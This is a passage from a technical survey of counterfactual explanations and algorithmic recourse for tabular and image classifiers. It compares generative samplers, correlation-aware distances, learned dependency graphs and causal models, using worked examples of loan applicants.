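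The final selection can also undo some of the realism, because picking the nearest of many candidates favours unusual ones at the edge of the data. In the first version of the paper, when MCCE did not yet include the decision, Redelmeier and colleagues measured the average distance from each counterfactual to the five nearest training cases. On Adult it was 0.18 for MCCE, 0.12 for REVISE and 0.05 for C-CHVAE. For one borrower in another dataset, allowing six changes instead of five would have brought the counterfactual very close to real cases.

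The final version replaced this measure with a test in which a random forest classified cases as generated or real. Its accuracy was only 56% to 63%, which is a good result for the generator. But the test used the generated data from before the selection, so it provides little evidence about the counterfactuals people would receive.

### Adversarial random forests

*COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) addresses the selection problem by making density one of the criteria. It generates counterfactuals with an *adversarial random forest*. A random forest is first trained to distinguish real cases from fake data that ignore all links between features. Better fakes are then made by mixing values only among real cases that share a leaf, and a new forest is trained to distinguish these from the real cases. This repeats until the forest can no longer separate the two, at which point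 the features within each leaf are roughly independent. The density is then a weighted sum over leaves of products of single-feature densities, much like the density in a sum-product network.

Adding the model's prediction to the data as another feature lets the forest generate cases with the requested prediction. The forest can also hold any other features at the applicant's values. One version of the method picks a few features that strongly affect the applicant's prediction, samples new values for those alone, and discards invalid results. It returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on distance, sparsity and density together, and the user chooses among them.

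Dandl and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true density they knew. Their counterfactuals were on average more plausible than those of three rival methods, and the simplest version was the fastest. Across all methods and datasets, the forest's density estimates had a median correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for the distance to the nearest real case. They used only ten factuals per dataset, and they didn't test how much the prediction feature contributes.

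The example with real data concerns a low-rated coffee from Taiwan, a Typica grown at 800 metres. One counterfactual changes the country to Colombia, the variety to Caturra, which is the most common among the Colombian coffees in the data, and the altitude to 1,736 metres. Another changes only the altitude, to 953 metres. The first shows that the forest has learned which features go together, but a Taiwanese grower would probably prefer the second.

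### Training a generator once

The methods described so far run a new search or draw new samples for each applicant. Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, train a neural network to produce the counterfactual directly, so most of the computing happens once, in advance.

PAR first fits one sum-product network to the accepted class and another to the denied class. It then trains a generator to propose changes that lead to approval, that produce cases likely in the accepted class and unlikely in the denied one, and that keep the number of changed features within a limit. Numerical features are divided into bins, and the generator gives a probability for every bin of each changeable feature. PAR enforces known rules, such as age never falling, by blocking the forbidden bins. It then picks the most likely bin for each feature separately. This could combine parts of two different kinds of borrower,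 so training also penalises the generator for spreading its probability over many bins. An optional final search reverses unneeded changes and repairs invalid results.

On the Adult data, PAR took a median of 0.2 seconds per person, or 1.1 seconds with the final search, compared with 17.7 seconds for LiCE, the mixed-integer method of Němeček and colleagues. With the final search, 98% of PAR's counterfactuals were valid, compared with 92% of LiCE's. On the German credit data, 100% of PAR's counterfactuals and 99% of LiCE's were valid, but PAR's changed 3.6 features, compared with 1.2 for LiCE's, and were about thirteen times as far from the original inputs.

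The generator's inputs may explain those large moves. It receives the applicant's fixed features, a score for how typical the applicant is of accepted cases, and a summary of how distant and how typical the nearest accepted cases are. It doesn't receive the applicant's income, savings or other changeable features. Two applicants with the same inputs therefore get the same proposal, apart from the blocked bins, even if their finances differ. Only the final search compares the proposal with each applicant's current features.

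Two of the paper's other comparisons need caution. The likelihood scores, which favour PAR over its rivals, aren't comparable because Sabu and colleagues measured PAR's on binned data and the rivals' on the original features. On Give Me Some Credit, they report 99% validity for PAR and 6% for LiCE, but Němeček and colleagues found a counterfactual for every borrower with one version of LiCE, so the two papers can't have been measuring the same thing.

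In the most informative experiment, Sabu and colleagues dropped the reward for validity from the training objective and kept only the two likelihood terms. On Adult, 87% of the counterfactuals were still valid, but only 18% were on Give Me Some Credit and almost none on the German credit data. A conditional VAE in the same paper also produced mostly invalid counterfactuals, with 17% valid on Adult and 42% on the German data. The model often doesn't assign a counterfactual to the target class even when it resembles that class, so a generator needs either the model's feedback during training or a filter afterwards.

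PAR can reuse a trained generator only while the list of fixed features stays the same. If one applicant can't move house and another can't change jobs, each needs a different generator. Retraining requires only samples from the fitted density models, not the original records, but it loses much of the speed that training in advance was meant to provide.

### Images

Blurring is a bigger problem for images, where people notice it immediately. CounterFlow, an image method by Sevellec and colleagues, uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to gradually transform one set of images into another. This avoids blurring because the method never rebuilds the image from a short code.

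During training, CounterFlow pairs an image $x_0$ from one class with an image $x_1$ from another and blends them in some proportion, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. A single network, used for every pair of classes, learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the blend and the two class labels. An extra training term favors steps that bring the classifier's prediction closer to the target class. To explain a new image, CounterFlow starts from the image itself and follows the predicted directions for 40 small steps.

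The choice of training pairs determines what the network learns to preserve. CounterFlow pairs each image with the most similar available image from the other class, using VAE codes to measure similarity, so a thin, slanted 4 tends to be paired with a thin, slanted 5. On both datasets, random pairing produced counterfactuals that were further from both the original class and the target class.

Sevellec and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. It changed the prediction as requested for 99.6% of the digits and all the photographs. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares summary statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. On the photographs, the distance to the target class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for C3LT, an older method built on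 a generative adversarial network. FastDiME, which steers a diffusion model with the classifier's gradients, changed only 16% of predictions and needed about 900 times as much computation per image.

In most of Sevellec and colleagues' examples, the prediction flips early, and the remaining steps make the image a better example of its new class. REVISE would have stopped at the flip. The later steps probably account for much of the realism, but they also add changes that weren't needed to flip the prediction. The paper doesn't measure how many, because its measure of closeness compares the counterfactuals with the original class as a whole, not with the individual images they came from. The photographs are also only 32 pixels wide, so the method has not yet been shown to work at a useful size.

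### Matching the generator to the data

For a table with a modest number of features, some of them categorical, the tree-based samplers are the sensible first choice. They work with any model, don't need a graphics processor, and only produce values that make sense on their own. MCCE works less well on tables with many features, because a random draw rarely matches the applicant on most of them. On FICO, it changed an average of 12.7 of the 22 features, even after choosing the sparsest of 1,000 candidates. Holding most features fixed before sampling, as Dandl and colleagues do, is a better approach for such tables.

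Latent search makes more sense when a short code can summarise many related measurements and small changes to most of them are acceptable. Dandl and colleagues themselves recommend neural networks for images and text. For images, the evidence favours methods that work on the pixels. Sevellec and colleagues tested a rival method that works on VAE codes, LeapFactual, only on the digits, because errors in reconstructing the photographs would have outweighed everything else. PAR suits a lender that answers many applicants under one set of rules, but only with the final search enabled.

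All of these methods risk misrepresenting small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about 1% of a VAE's training error, so reconstructing its members as if they were like everyone else adds little to the total. The density models in PAR don't divide a group of fewer than 200 cases any further, and the whole German credit dataset has only 1,000 people. Information about small groups is sometimes lost before training starts. Most of the methods that Redelmeier and colleagues compared can't handle a categorical feature with more than two values, so the researchers reduced each such feature to its most common value and "other". In the Adult dataset, this merged 40 of the 41 countries of origin into "other".

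A self-employed applicant may then get a counterfactual with the finances of an employee, and it will still fit the distribution the generator learned. Holding the employment type fixed helps only if the records contain enough self-employed borrowers for the generator to learn what their finances look like. A lender can check this beforehand by generating a few thousand cases and comparing each group's share and typical finances with those in the records.

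## Moving correlated features together

A density threshold or a generative model can rule out unrealistic end points, but neither shows what happens to the rest of a case when someone changes one feature. Most searches settle this by default. They add a change $\delta$ to the factual,

$$x' = x + \delta$$

and measure the cost from $\delta$ alone. Any feature whose entry in $\delta$ is zero stays exactly as it was, which is the assumption of *independently manipulable features*. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, point out that anyone who presents the difference between factual and counterfactual as advice makes the same assumption. The thesis-length study *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives a simple case where it fails: someone who changes jobs will probably see their salary change too, at no extra cost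 to them.

The assumption does no harm when a feature is unrelated to the others. It also holds when someone corrects an error in a record, as Wachter and colleagues argued, and for settings that a person controls outright, such as the hour a company sends an email. It fails for much of a person's finances. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) describes an applicant who needs a higher income to get a loan. She could earn a promotion, which would come with more time in her current job and further help her application. She could also move to another employer, but that would reset her time in the job and might get her rejected despite the higher income.

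### Two features with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose income and savings follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and each is standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant with average income and savings raises her income by 2 and leaves her savings unchanged. People with an income of 2 have average savings of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so her savings are 2.67 standard deviations below the average for her new income.

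The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual such a combination is:

$$D(x, \mu) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. For two standardised features with values $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, the squared distance from the centre is

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

At (2, 0) this gives a squared distance of 4/0.36, or a distance of 3.33. At (2, 1.6), where savings have risen to their expected value, the squared distance is 1.44/0.36, or a distance of 2.00. About one person in 260 is further from the centre than the first point, and about one in seven is further than the second. A search that minimises Euclidean distance would still pick the first point, the less realistic of the two, because its Euclidean distance is 2 and the second point's is 2.56.

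Dependence also affects how much the applicant's income has to rise. If the model approves anyone whose income and savings add up to 2, and savings actually rise with income, she needs an increase in income of only 1.11 standard deviations instead of 2. If the second feature is instead debt, which counts against her and rises with income in the same way, each standard deviation of income adds only 0.2 to her score, so she needs an increase of 10 standard deviations.

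### Distances that take correlation into account

The simplest remedy is to change the distance measure used in the search. *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) uses the Mahalanobis distance between the factual and the counterfactual, and penalizes counterfactuals with a high local outlier factor. The method needs the recorded cases and a model that a mixed-integer solver can handle.

Minimizing this distance moves correlated features together, so no separate step is needed. The smallest change that raises income by 2 also raises savings by exactly 1.6. For a linear model with weights $w$, the smallest change that reaches a given score is proportional to $\Sigma w$, so it moves every feature correlated with the score, including those with zero weight.

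The outlier penalty matters because a distance between two cases measures only whether the change is typical. Someone with an income of −1 and savings of 1 has an unusual combination, 3.16 from the centre. Raising income alone by 2 would move them to (1, 1), a very ordinary combination only 1.05 from the centre. Raising savings by 1.6 as well would move them to (1, 2.6), exactly as unusual as their starting point. Yet the Mahalanobis distance is 3.33 for the first change and 2.00 for the second.

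The result also depends on which records go into the covariance matrix. Imagine two equally large classes in which income and savings are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the target class averages 3 more on both. In the combined data the two features have a correlation of 0.69, so using a distance based on those data will move them together. In a distance based on either class alone, they are unrelated. The combined distance is better for moving a counterfactual towards the target class, but its correlation comes entirely from the difference between the classes.

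*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) compares a related covariance-based distance with the Euclidean one on four datasets. Counterfactuals found with the covariance-based distance had more neighbours with the requested label and did not do significantly worse on the other measures, though the search took longer. This is decent evidence that they are closer to real members of the class, but the comparison doesn't test whether anyone could change the features in that way.

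### Separating the action from its effects

A covariance-based distance treats all the changes alike, so an applicant can't tell which ones she has to make and which should follow. Artelt and Hammer separate the two. Their search looks for an action $a$ and works out the counterfactual from it:

$$x' = x + R\,a$$

$R$ is the correlation matrix. The search minimises the size of the action instead of the total change. In the example, the action (2, 0) produces the change (2, 1.6). The matrix can come from data or partly from experts, and it can differ between groups of people. Because the formula is linear, the search remains convex for convex models.

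The formula changes the cost of a counterfactual but rarely excludes one. The search can still reach (2, 0) with an action of 5.56 on income and −4.44 on savings, at a total cost of 10. The formula also adds to each feature part of the action on the other, so someone who raises both by 1 ends up with an increase of 1.8 in each. This is hard to justify if the original increases already included everything she earned and saved.

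Artelt and Hammer compared their method with the plain search on three datasets. On the flower and wine datasets, the two methods mostly changed the same features, while on the breast cancer dataset the features they changed differed by about two on average. For one flower, the plain search changed sepal length by −1.53, while their method instead changed petal width by −1.37.

That example understates the effect of dependence. To keep the estimates stable, they used a strong penalty that shrinks correlations towards zero. Petal length and petal width have a correlation of 0.96 in the full dataset, but only 0.17 in the matrix they used. When width falls by 1.37, petal length would fall by 0.23, but with the unshrunk correlation it would fall by about 1.3. The experiments measured only how much the two kinds of counterfactual differed, not which were more realistic.

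DEAR, the method of Pawelczyk and colleagues, learns the spread from data and so can capture curved relationships. The user chooses one feature, or a few, to act on. An autoencoder then describes each case by those features, $x_S$, and a code $v$ for everything else about the person. An extra penalty in training discourages the effect of $x_S$ on the other features from depending on the code. To make a counterfactual, DEAR changes the chosen features by $d$, keeps the code fixed, and decodes:

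$$x' = g(v,\; x_S + d)$$

The change in $x_S$ is the *direct* part, and whatever else the decoder $g$ changes is the *indirect* part. The search adjusts only $d$, but it follows the model's gradients, so the model must be differentiable.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested DEAR on census, criminal justice and credit data, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each. DEAR found a valid counterfactual for everyone. REVISE, which searches among an autoencoder's codes, succeeded for only 35% of people with the logistic regression on the census data. DEAR's median cost was up to about half that of rival methods. But all the rivals also try to stay close to real data, so the figures don't show how DEAR's cost compares with that of a plain search.

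Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old in the census data with a recorded capital loss of 60 and no working hours. DEAR directly changed only the capital loss, reducing it to 41. The decoder then raised capital gains from 0 to 307 and weekly hours from 0 to 24, and moved the person into a specialised occupation. People with this profile may well exist, but losing less money on investments does not cause someone to get a specialised job. The researchers warn against reading DEAR's output as causal.

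### Writing the relationships down as a graph

The dependence between features that an autoencoder learns is hard to inspect or correct. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, which uses a graph with arrows from some features (the parents) to others. An algorithm can learn the graph from data, experts can draw it, or experts can draw part of it and leave the rest to the algorithm. If a learned arrow conflicts with an expert's, DANCE deletes the learned one.

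The graph can hold two kinds of relationship. In the linear version, each feature has a predicted value, which is a weighted sum of its parents:

$$v_i = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{parents of } i} w_{p \to i}\; x'_p$$

The penalty for an unrealistic candidate is the average squared gap between $x'_i$ and $v_i$. For example, if an arrow of weight 0.8 runs from income to savings, and income rises to 2 while savings stay at 0, the squared gap for savings is 2.56. If savings rise to 1.6, the gap is zero. The probabilistic version divides features into bins and penalises values that are rare given the parents' values, so it can also handle forbidden combinations, such as a pregnant man.

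DANCE searches over complete candidates instead of automatically spreading a change to correlated features. It scores them on this penalty, validity, distance, the number of changes, and variety among the counterfactuals it returns. It needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier that provides them.

Bobek and colleagues compared DANCE with seven other methods on 140 datasets, using graphs learned from the data. DANCE ranked significantly better than the others overall on plausibility, number of features changed, and the model's confidence in the result. The plausibility result is weak evidence because the score was the same penalty that DANCE minimises. If a method respected real dependencies missing from the learned graph, that would not have improved its score.

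Bobek and colleagues also tried DANCE at a Polish email marketing company, with a graph drawn up by marketing experts. DANCE found a change that reversed the label for 65% of 5,000 campaigns that a classifier had labelled as poor. For a cosmetics campaign, it suggested removing the percentages and emojis from the subject line and sending the email at 8 a.m. instead of 11 a.m. But the classifier was right only 67% of the time, and they report no trial in which the company sent the altered emails. About 84% of the counterfactuals changed a single feature, and DANCE changed the sending hour far more often than any other feature. A company can set the hour without affecting the rest of the email, so this was a fairly easy test for a method designed to handle dependence between features.

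A lender that hasn't yet chosen a model could pick one that represents the dependencies between features. In *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026) use a classifier in which each feature follows a bell curve around a weighted sum of its parents, with separate weights for each class. The classifier assigns classes using Bayes' rule and needs labelled numerical data. This approach can't explain a model the lender already uses.

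The search for a counterfactual uses a form of Mahalanobis distance based on the covariance of the *factual's* class, so the change follows the pattern among refused applicants. It also requires the counterfactual to remain valid if the person slightly misses the suggested values. On diabetes data with eight features, one version of the search took about 2 seconds when the classifier ignored dependence and 872 seconds when it used a network of 18 arrows. Another version took less than a tenth of a second but can't guarantee the best answer. Liao and colleagues tested speed and robustness, but left testing whether people find the results plausible to later work.

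They also report that counterfactuals can fall into low-density regions when the classes are far apart. Suppose two equally common classes each have a standard deviation of 1 on a single score. If their centres are 4 apart, the target class's density at the boundary is 14% of its peak, but if they are 8 apart, it is only 0.03%. The blog post *Why Better Models Can Create Stranger Counterfactuals* presents this as a paradox in which a more faithful model leads to stranger explanations. The problem seems to be that the search stops at the boundary, as REVISE does, rather than the model's accuracy. Requiring a minimum density for the target class would make the search continue past the boundary and into that class.

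### Rules that the data can't supply

Some dependencies hold without exception, and population averages describe them badly. Getting a degree takes years, so a counterfactual that adds a degree should also increase the person's age. But in many countries younger adults have spent longer in education than their grandparents did, so age and schooling may be negatively correlated. A method that follows this correlation would lower an applicant's age when it added a degree.

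Hard rules can exclude unrealistic changes. The simplest are the limits that make a counterfactual actionable, such as treating sex and race as immutable, as *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) does. For the 45-year-old in the census data, a plain search returned a 58-year-old whose education level had fallen from 9 to 7. A rule that education never falls would have excluded that result. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that is zero when age or schooling rises and grows as it falls. Other terms in the search can still outweigh a penalty, so rejecting forbidden candidates outright, as DANCE does, is safer.

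Rules that link changes in two features can rule out more unrealistic counterfactuals. For the bank's 18-year-old applicant, one such rule is that years of work can rise by no more than age. This excludes the impossible counterfactual aged 24 with eight years of work and keeps the feasible one aged 25½.

The law or the lender can determine which features these rules must hold fixed, specialists can describe how features constrain each other, and only the applicant knows that she can't move house. A dataset with 23 features has 253 pairs of features, so specialists will miss some. They may also record conventions as if they were facts. For example, the email experts' rules advised limiting emotive punctuation in messages to businesses, but a company could break that convention. Because DANCE lets expert rules override learned ones, a mistaken expert rule stays in place even when the data contradict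 it.

Rules that hold features constant are also better suited to advice than to explanation. If the search can't change the visa applicant's country of birth, it can't show that country of birth determined the outcome.

### More features change

Counterfactuals that respect dependence change more features. In the income example, two features change instead of one, and in a dataset where every feature is correlated with the others, changing one can change them all. Bobek and colleagues measured this effect by running DANCE with and without its plausibility penalty. The penalty improved the plausibility score by about 20% and left the share of valid counterfactuals the same, but more features changed, the counterfactuals were less varied, and the model's confidence fell by about 10%.

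People often prefer short explanations, as the customers who judged cash-back offers did, so having to list more changed features is a drawback. Counting actions instead of changed features makes the list shorter. An applicant could read "raise your income by this much" as the advice, with the expected rise in savings listed separately as a consequence. Artelt and Hammer's method and DEAR both provide the information needed to separate the two. But the shorter list is accurate only if the consequences follow from the action, and for the 45-year-old with the capital loss they would not.

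### Which feature moves which

A correlation is the same in both directions. With a correlation of 0.8, people whose income is 2 have average savings of 1.6, and people whose savings are 2 have an average income of 1.6. If higher income leads people to save more, a raise will increase savings, but saving more will not bring a raise. If both depend on something else, such as a wealthy family, changing one may not change the other. The point (2, 1.6) is equally realistic in every case, but the applicant should expect to reach it after a raise only if higher income leads people to save more.

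Adding arrows to a graph doesn't establish which feature influences the other if the arrows are learned from the same data. The algorithm that DANCE used to learn its graphs infers the arrows' direction by assuming that relationships are linear and that the unexplained variation is not bell-shaped. In the income example, all the variation is bell-shaped, so an arrow from income to savings fits exactly as well as one from savings to income. Bobek and colleagues therefore use their learned graphs to describe what is plausible and don't claim that the arrows are causal.

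Advice can fail if it assumes the wrong causal direction between two features. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) describe a mortgage applicant whose lender can't tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each explanation leads to another refusal if the other explanation is true. Changing both savings and debt directly would get the mortgage either way, with slightly more effort.

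## Using a causal model to work out what an action changes

The mortgage lender couldn't tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. A *structural causal model* makes the direction explicit by stating how each feature comes about. It has one equation per feature:

$$x_i = h_i(\text{pa}_i,\, u_i)$$

Here $\text{pa}_i$ are the feature's direct causes, or *parents*, and $u_i$ stands for everything else that influences the feature but isn't in the data, such as luck or habits. The model also includes a probability distribution for these unobserved factors. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to every feature it directly influences.

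An *intervention* replaces one feature's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Correlation is symmetric, but the effect of an intervention depends on which feature influences the other. If income influences spending, a raise will change what someone spends, but spending less won't change their income.

### Three steps for one person

Karimi and colleagues work out the result of an action in three steps from Judea Pearl's work on causality. They infer the person's unobserved factors, apply the action, and then recompute every feature the action affects.

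The 18-year-old applicant who has never worked shows how this goes. Suppose that people who start full-time work stay in it, so that

$$\text{years of work} = \text{age} - 16 + u$$

The factor $u$ is 0 for someone who started at 16 and negative for someone who started later. The applicant's record gives $0 = 18 - 16 + u$, so her $u$ is −2. Her action is to start work now and wait. Recomputing her years of work at each later age shows that she reaches the bank's threshold at 25½, as before. The 24-year-old with eight years of work has a $u$ of 0, which the applicant can't get by waiting.

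When the unobserved factor is simply added to the rest of the equation, it cancels out. A feature that the person doesn't act on then moves by as much as its parents move it:

$$x_i' = x_i + h_i(\text{pa}_i') - h_i(\text{pa}_i)$$

The search now looks for the action that takes the least effort and leads to approval, instead of the nearest approved case, and the two can differ a lot. Karimi and colleagues prove that someone who changes exactly the features listed in an ordinary counterfactual will in general reach that counterfactual only if none of those features influences another.

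One test used the German credit data, with equations fitted by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, the plain search recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 refused applicants, the plain search's recommendations took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These reductions in effort depend on the fitted equations being right. The comparison also could not have favoured the plain search, because the causal search can choose any action that the plain search can.

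The lender also has to decide whether an action adds to what would have happened anyway or replaces it. Take the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, who saves 30% of any extra salary. She gets a $5,000 raise and a $2,500 gift from her family. If the gift comes on top of the $1,500 she saves from the raise, her balance rises to $29,000 and she qualifies. A lender that treats the gift as fixing her balance at $27,500 leaves out that saving and wrongly predicts a refusal. Karimi and colleagues call an action that adds to the existing equation an *additive* intervention, and one that overrides it a *hard* intervention.

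A causal model can also represent features that can change but that nobody can change directly, such as a credit score. A counterfactual search that assumes independent features must either let an applicant set her score directly or hold it fixed. In a causal model, she can't set the score directly, but it still changes when she pays off a debt.

### A raise or a spending cut

In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) give an example in which spending depends on income. Both are measured from the average, in units of one standard deviation of income. Spending rises by $a$ for each unit of income, and an unobserved factor accounts for the rest. The model approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 falls short by 0.5.

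A raise of $\delta$ increases her spending by $a\delta$, so she needs

$$(1 + \delta) - (0.5 + a\delta) \ge 1, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \delta \ge \frac{0.5}{1-a}$$

If spending doesn't respond to income, $a$ is 0 and a raise of 0.5 is enough. If $a$ is 0.5, she needs a raise of 1. A raise of 0.5 would take her income to 1.5 and her spending to 0.75, and the lender would refuse her again. If $a$ is 1 or more, her spending rises by at least as much as her income, so no raise will get her the loan.

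She could cut her spending instead. With $a$ at 0.5, the causal model gives a cut of 0.5, because her income stays at 1. If the unobserved factor in spending has a standard deviation of 1, the covariance of income and spending is 0.5 and the variance of spending is 1.25, so people who spend one unit less earn 0.4 less on average. A method that moves correlated features together would therefore lower her income by 0.4 for each unit she cuts, and would give a cut of 0.83.

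The same method gets the raise right, because people who earn one unit more do spend 0.5 more. It gives a correct answer when the applicant acts on the cause and a wrong one when she acts on the effect. Which feature is the cause doesn't show in the data. A model in which spending drives income, with an effect of 0.4, produces exactly the same cloud of points, and there the right answers are the other way round:

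| Action | Needed if income drives spending | Needed if spending drives income | Correlation-based method asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Spending cut | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The correlation-based method recommends too large a change here because the side effects work against the applicant. Where the side effects would help her, as with salary and savings, it can recommend too small a change.

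### When only the graph is known

A lender will rarely have the equations. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* describes three levels of question, each needing stronger assumptions than the last, and notes that many of these assumptions can't be tested directly. Recorded data are enough to show which features are associated. Predicting an action's average effect also requires the causal graph, and predicting its effect on a particular person requires the equations.

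Plečko and colleagues prove that even perfect data may not be enough to work out what happens to one person. Suppose a course adds one point to people's scores on average, and the lender requires a score of 1. Without the course, the average score is 0 and one applicant scores 0.5. If the unobserved factor that puts her above average still helps her after the course, she will score 1.5. But the course might suit weak applicants and hold back strong ones, in which case she would stay at 0.5. If the unobserved factor is distributed symmetrically around zero, the spread of scores with and without the course is the same in both cases. A randomised experiment couldn't distinguish them, because it measures each person's score either with the course or without it, but not both.

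Additional assumptions can close the gap. Li and colleagues describe an approach from 2020 by Karimi, von Kügelgen and others for a lender that knows the graph but not the equations. It assumes that the unobserved factor is simply added to the rest of the equation, which rules out the reversal in the example. It then fits each equation with a *Gaussian process*, a method that returns a whole range of curves compatible with the data instead of a single best one. Running the three steps on many of these curves gives a range of possible model scores $s$ for the applicant. An action counts as successful if

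$$\mathbb{E}[s] \ge 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[s]}$$

If $\gamma$ is 2 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average score must be at least 0.6. The same 2020 work offers an alternative that avoids assumptions about individual outcomes, but Plečko and colleagues point out that its advice is no longer specific to the applicant's recorded features.

Li and colleagues' simulations suggest how much the equations matter. One simulation had three features with curved relationships, and the search was given the correct graph. With straight-line equations fitted to 128 records, the search found an action for nearly everyone, but only 65% of the actions worked in the simulated world. With Gaussian processes, which can fit curves, and the safety margin, it found an action for 89% of people, and 99% of those actions worked. The two searches also measured the effort an action requires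 differently, so the curves and the margin may not explain the whole difference.

### What changes between two applications

These methods all assume that the person's unobserved factors stay the same. Plečko and colleagues object that someone who follows the advice reapplies later, when some of those factors will have changed.

Their example is a student resitting an exam:

$$\text{score} = \text{attendance} + 2 \times \text{ability} - \text{stress} + \text{sleep}$$

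Attendance is 1 for students who went to office hours and 0 for the rest. The other factors are unobserved, and each has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The pass mark is 1, and a student who skipped office hours scored 0. By the three steps, her unobserved factors add up to 0, so attending would have raised her score to exactly the pass mark. But only her ability carries over to the resit, while stress and sleep take new values. Given what the university can observe, her chance of passing the resit after attending office hours is 50%.

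By the same equations, she would have a 29% chance if she skipped office hours again, so attending adds only about 21 percentage points. If students resitting the exam are typically more stressed and less rested, each by one standard deviation, her chance after attending falls to 14%. Plečko and colleagues rule out such a shift with a condition they call *post-recourse stability*, which allows factors to take new values but requires those values to come from the same distribution as before.

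Their method applies this to real features by using ranks. It first finds the applicant's rank among people with the same parent values. For example, she might spend more than 80% of people with her income do. It then draws a new rank using a *copula*, a formula for how the old and new ranks depend on each other, and looks up the spending at that rank among people with her new income. One number, $\tau$, sets the strength of the dependence. The new rank is the same as the old one when $\tau$ is 1 and unrelated to it when $\tau$ is 0.

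In the income example, the applicant spends exactly the average for her income. A raise of 1 guarantees her the loan only if her spending keeps the same rank among people with her new income. If her rank may change, she has an even chance, since her spending is as likely to end up above the required level as below it. If her new rank were unrelated to the old one, she would need a raise of about 3.6 for a 90% chance of approval. The smallest action that works under fixed conditions is therefore a poor target for someone who will apply again under new ones.

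Records that show each person only once contain no information about $\tau$, so a lender has to try several values and see how much the answer changes. Plečko and colleagues did this with refused applicants in the HELOC data who had a poor payment history and were using more than half of their credit limit. The action improved payment history and credit use to fixed levels. As $\tau$ fell from 1 to 0.7, the predicted results for the same action varied more. They assumed a causal graph that sorted ten features into five groups, where each group could influence all the later ones.

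### Before-and-after records

A lender that records the same people before and after they act can estimate $\tau$ and check whether the copula fits. Only refused applicants have a reason to act, so these records never represent everyone. Plečko and colleagues designed their test to account for this.

They had no real records of this kind, so they simulated them from the HELOC data, using 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after pairs. When they generated the pairs with the assumed copula, the test raised false alarms at about the intended rate. When they made everybody's rank improve after acting, which breaks the stability condition, the test usually detected the violation.

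If the test fails, a lender with many pairs can drop the copula and predict each feature after the action from its earlier value and from its parents' values before and after. The earlier value helps because it contains information about what persists in a person. For linear equations, Plečko and colleagues prove that, with enough data, including the earlier value multiplies the variance of the prediction error by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the unobserved factors at the two times. A correlation of two-thirds therefore reduces the variance by 44%. In the simulation where everybody's rank improved, these predictions were more accurate than those from the copula or from a method that ignored earlier values.

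The method's weak point is that it can correct for differences between those who act and those who don't only if the data capture these differences. People who follow the advice may be more determined in ways nobody recorded, and Plečko and colleagues leave this case to later work. This seems likely to be the usual situation. Somebody who spends a year paying off debt because a bank suggested it probably differs from somebody who ignores the letter, and the records would then make the advice look more effective than it would be for others.

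### When several graphs fit

So far the lender has known which way the arrows point. Graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences between features, and without further assumptions, the lender cannot use ordinary data to tell them apart, however much it has. The two versions of the income example are Markov equivalent.

Li and colleagues fit a separate set of equations to every graph in such a group and look for the smallest action that succeeds under all of them. In the income example, the smallest such single action is a spending cut of 0.83. Such an action may not exist. For example, if the model used only spending and the applicant could change only her income, no raise would help her under the graph in which spending drives income. Li and colleagues therefore also offer a relaxed method, in which the action must succeed under only a chosen share of the graphs.

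Letting an action fail under some of the graphs that fit the data gives more people a recommendation, but fewer people may end up with one that works. In a simulation with twenty features in a chain, twenty graphs fitted the data. When an action had to succeed under all twenty, 341 of 1,000 people got a recommendation, and it worked for 251. When an action had to succeed under only 80% of the graphs, 436 people got a recommendation, but it worked for 184. The relaxed rule lets an action fail under four graphs, and the true graph may be among them. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so nothing available to the lender would have revealed the problem.

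In the simulated loan data, the results depended more on whether applicants could increase their savings directly than on the number of candidate graphs. With four graphs, the strict method found an action to recommend for 94% of applicants if they could do this, and for only 20% if they couldn't. Adding four more graphs hardly changed the higher figure but reduced the lower one to 2%. When there were eight graphs and applicants couldn't increase their savings directly, requiring success under only half of the graphs raised the number of people with a recommendation from 19 to 202 in 1,000, and more people actually succeeded. Relaxing the requirement can therefore be worthwhile when the strict method leaves almost everyone without a recommendation.

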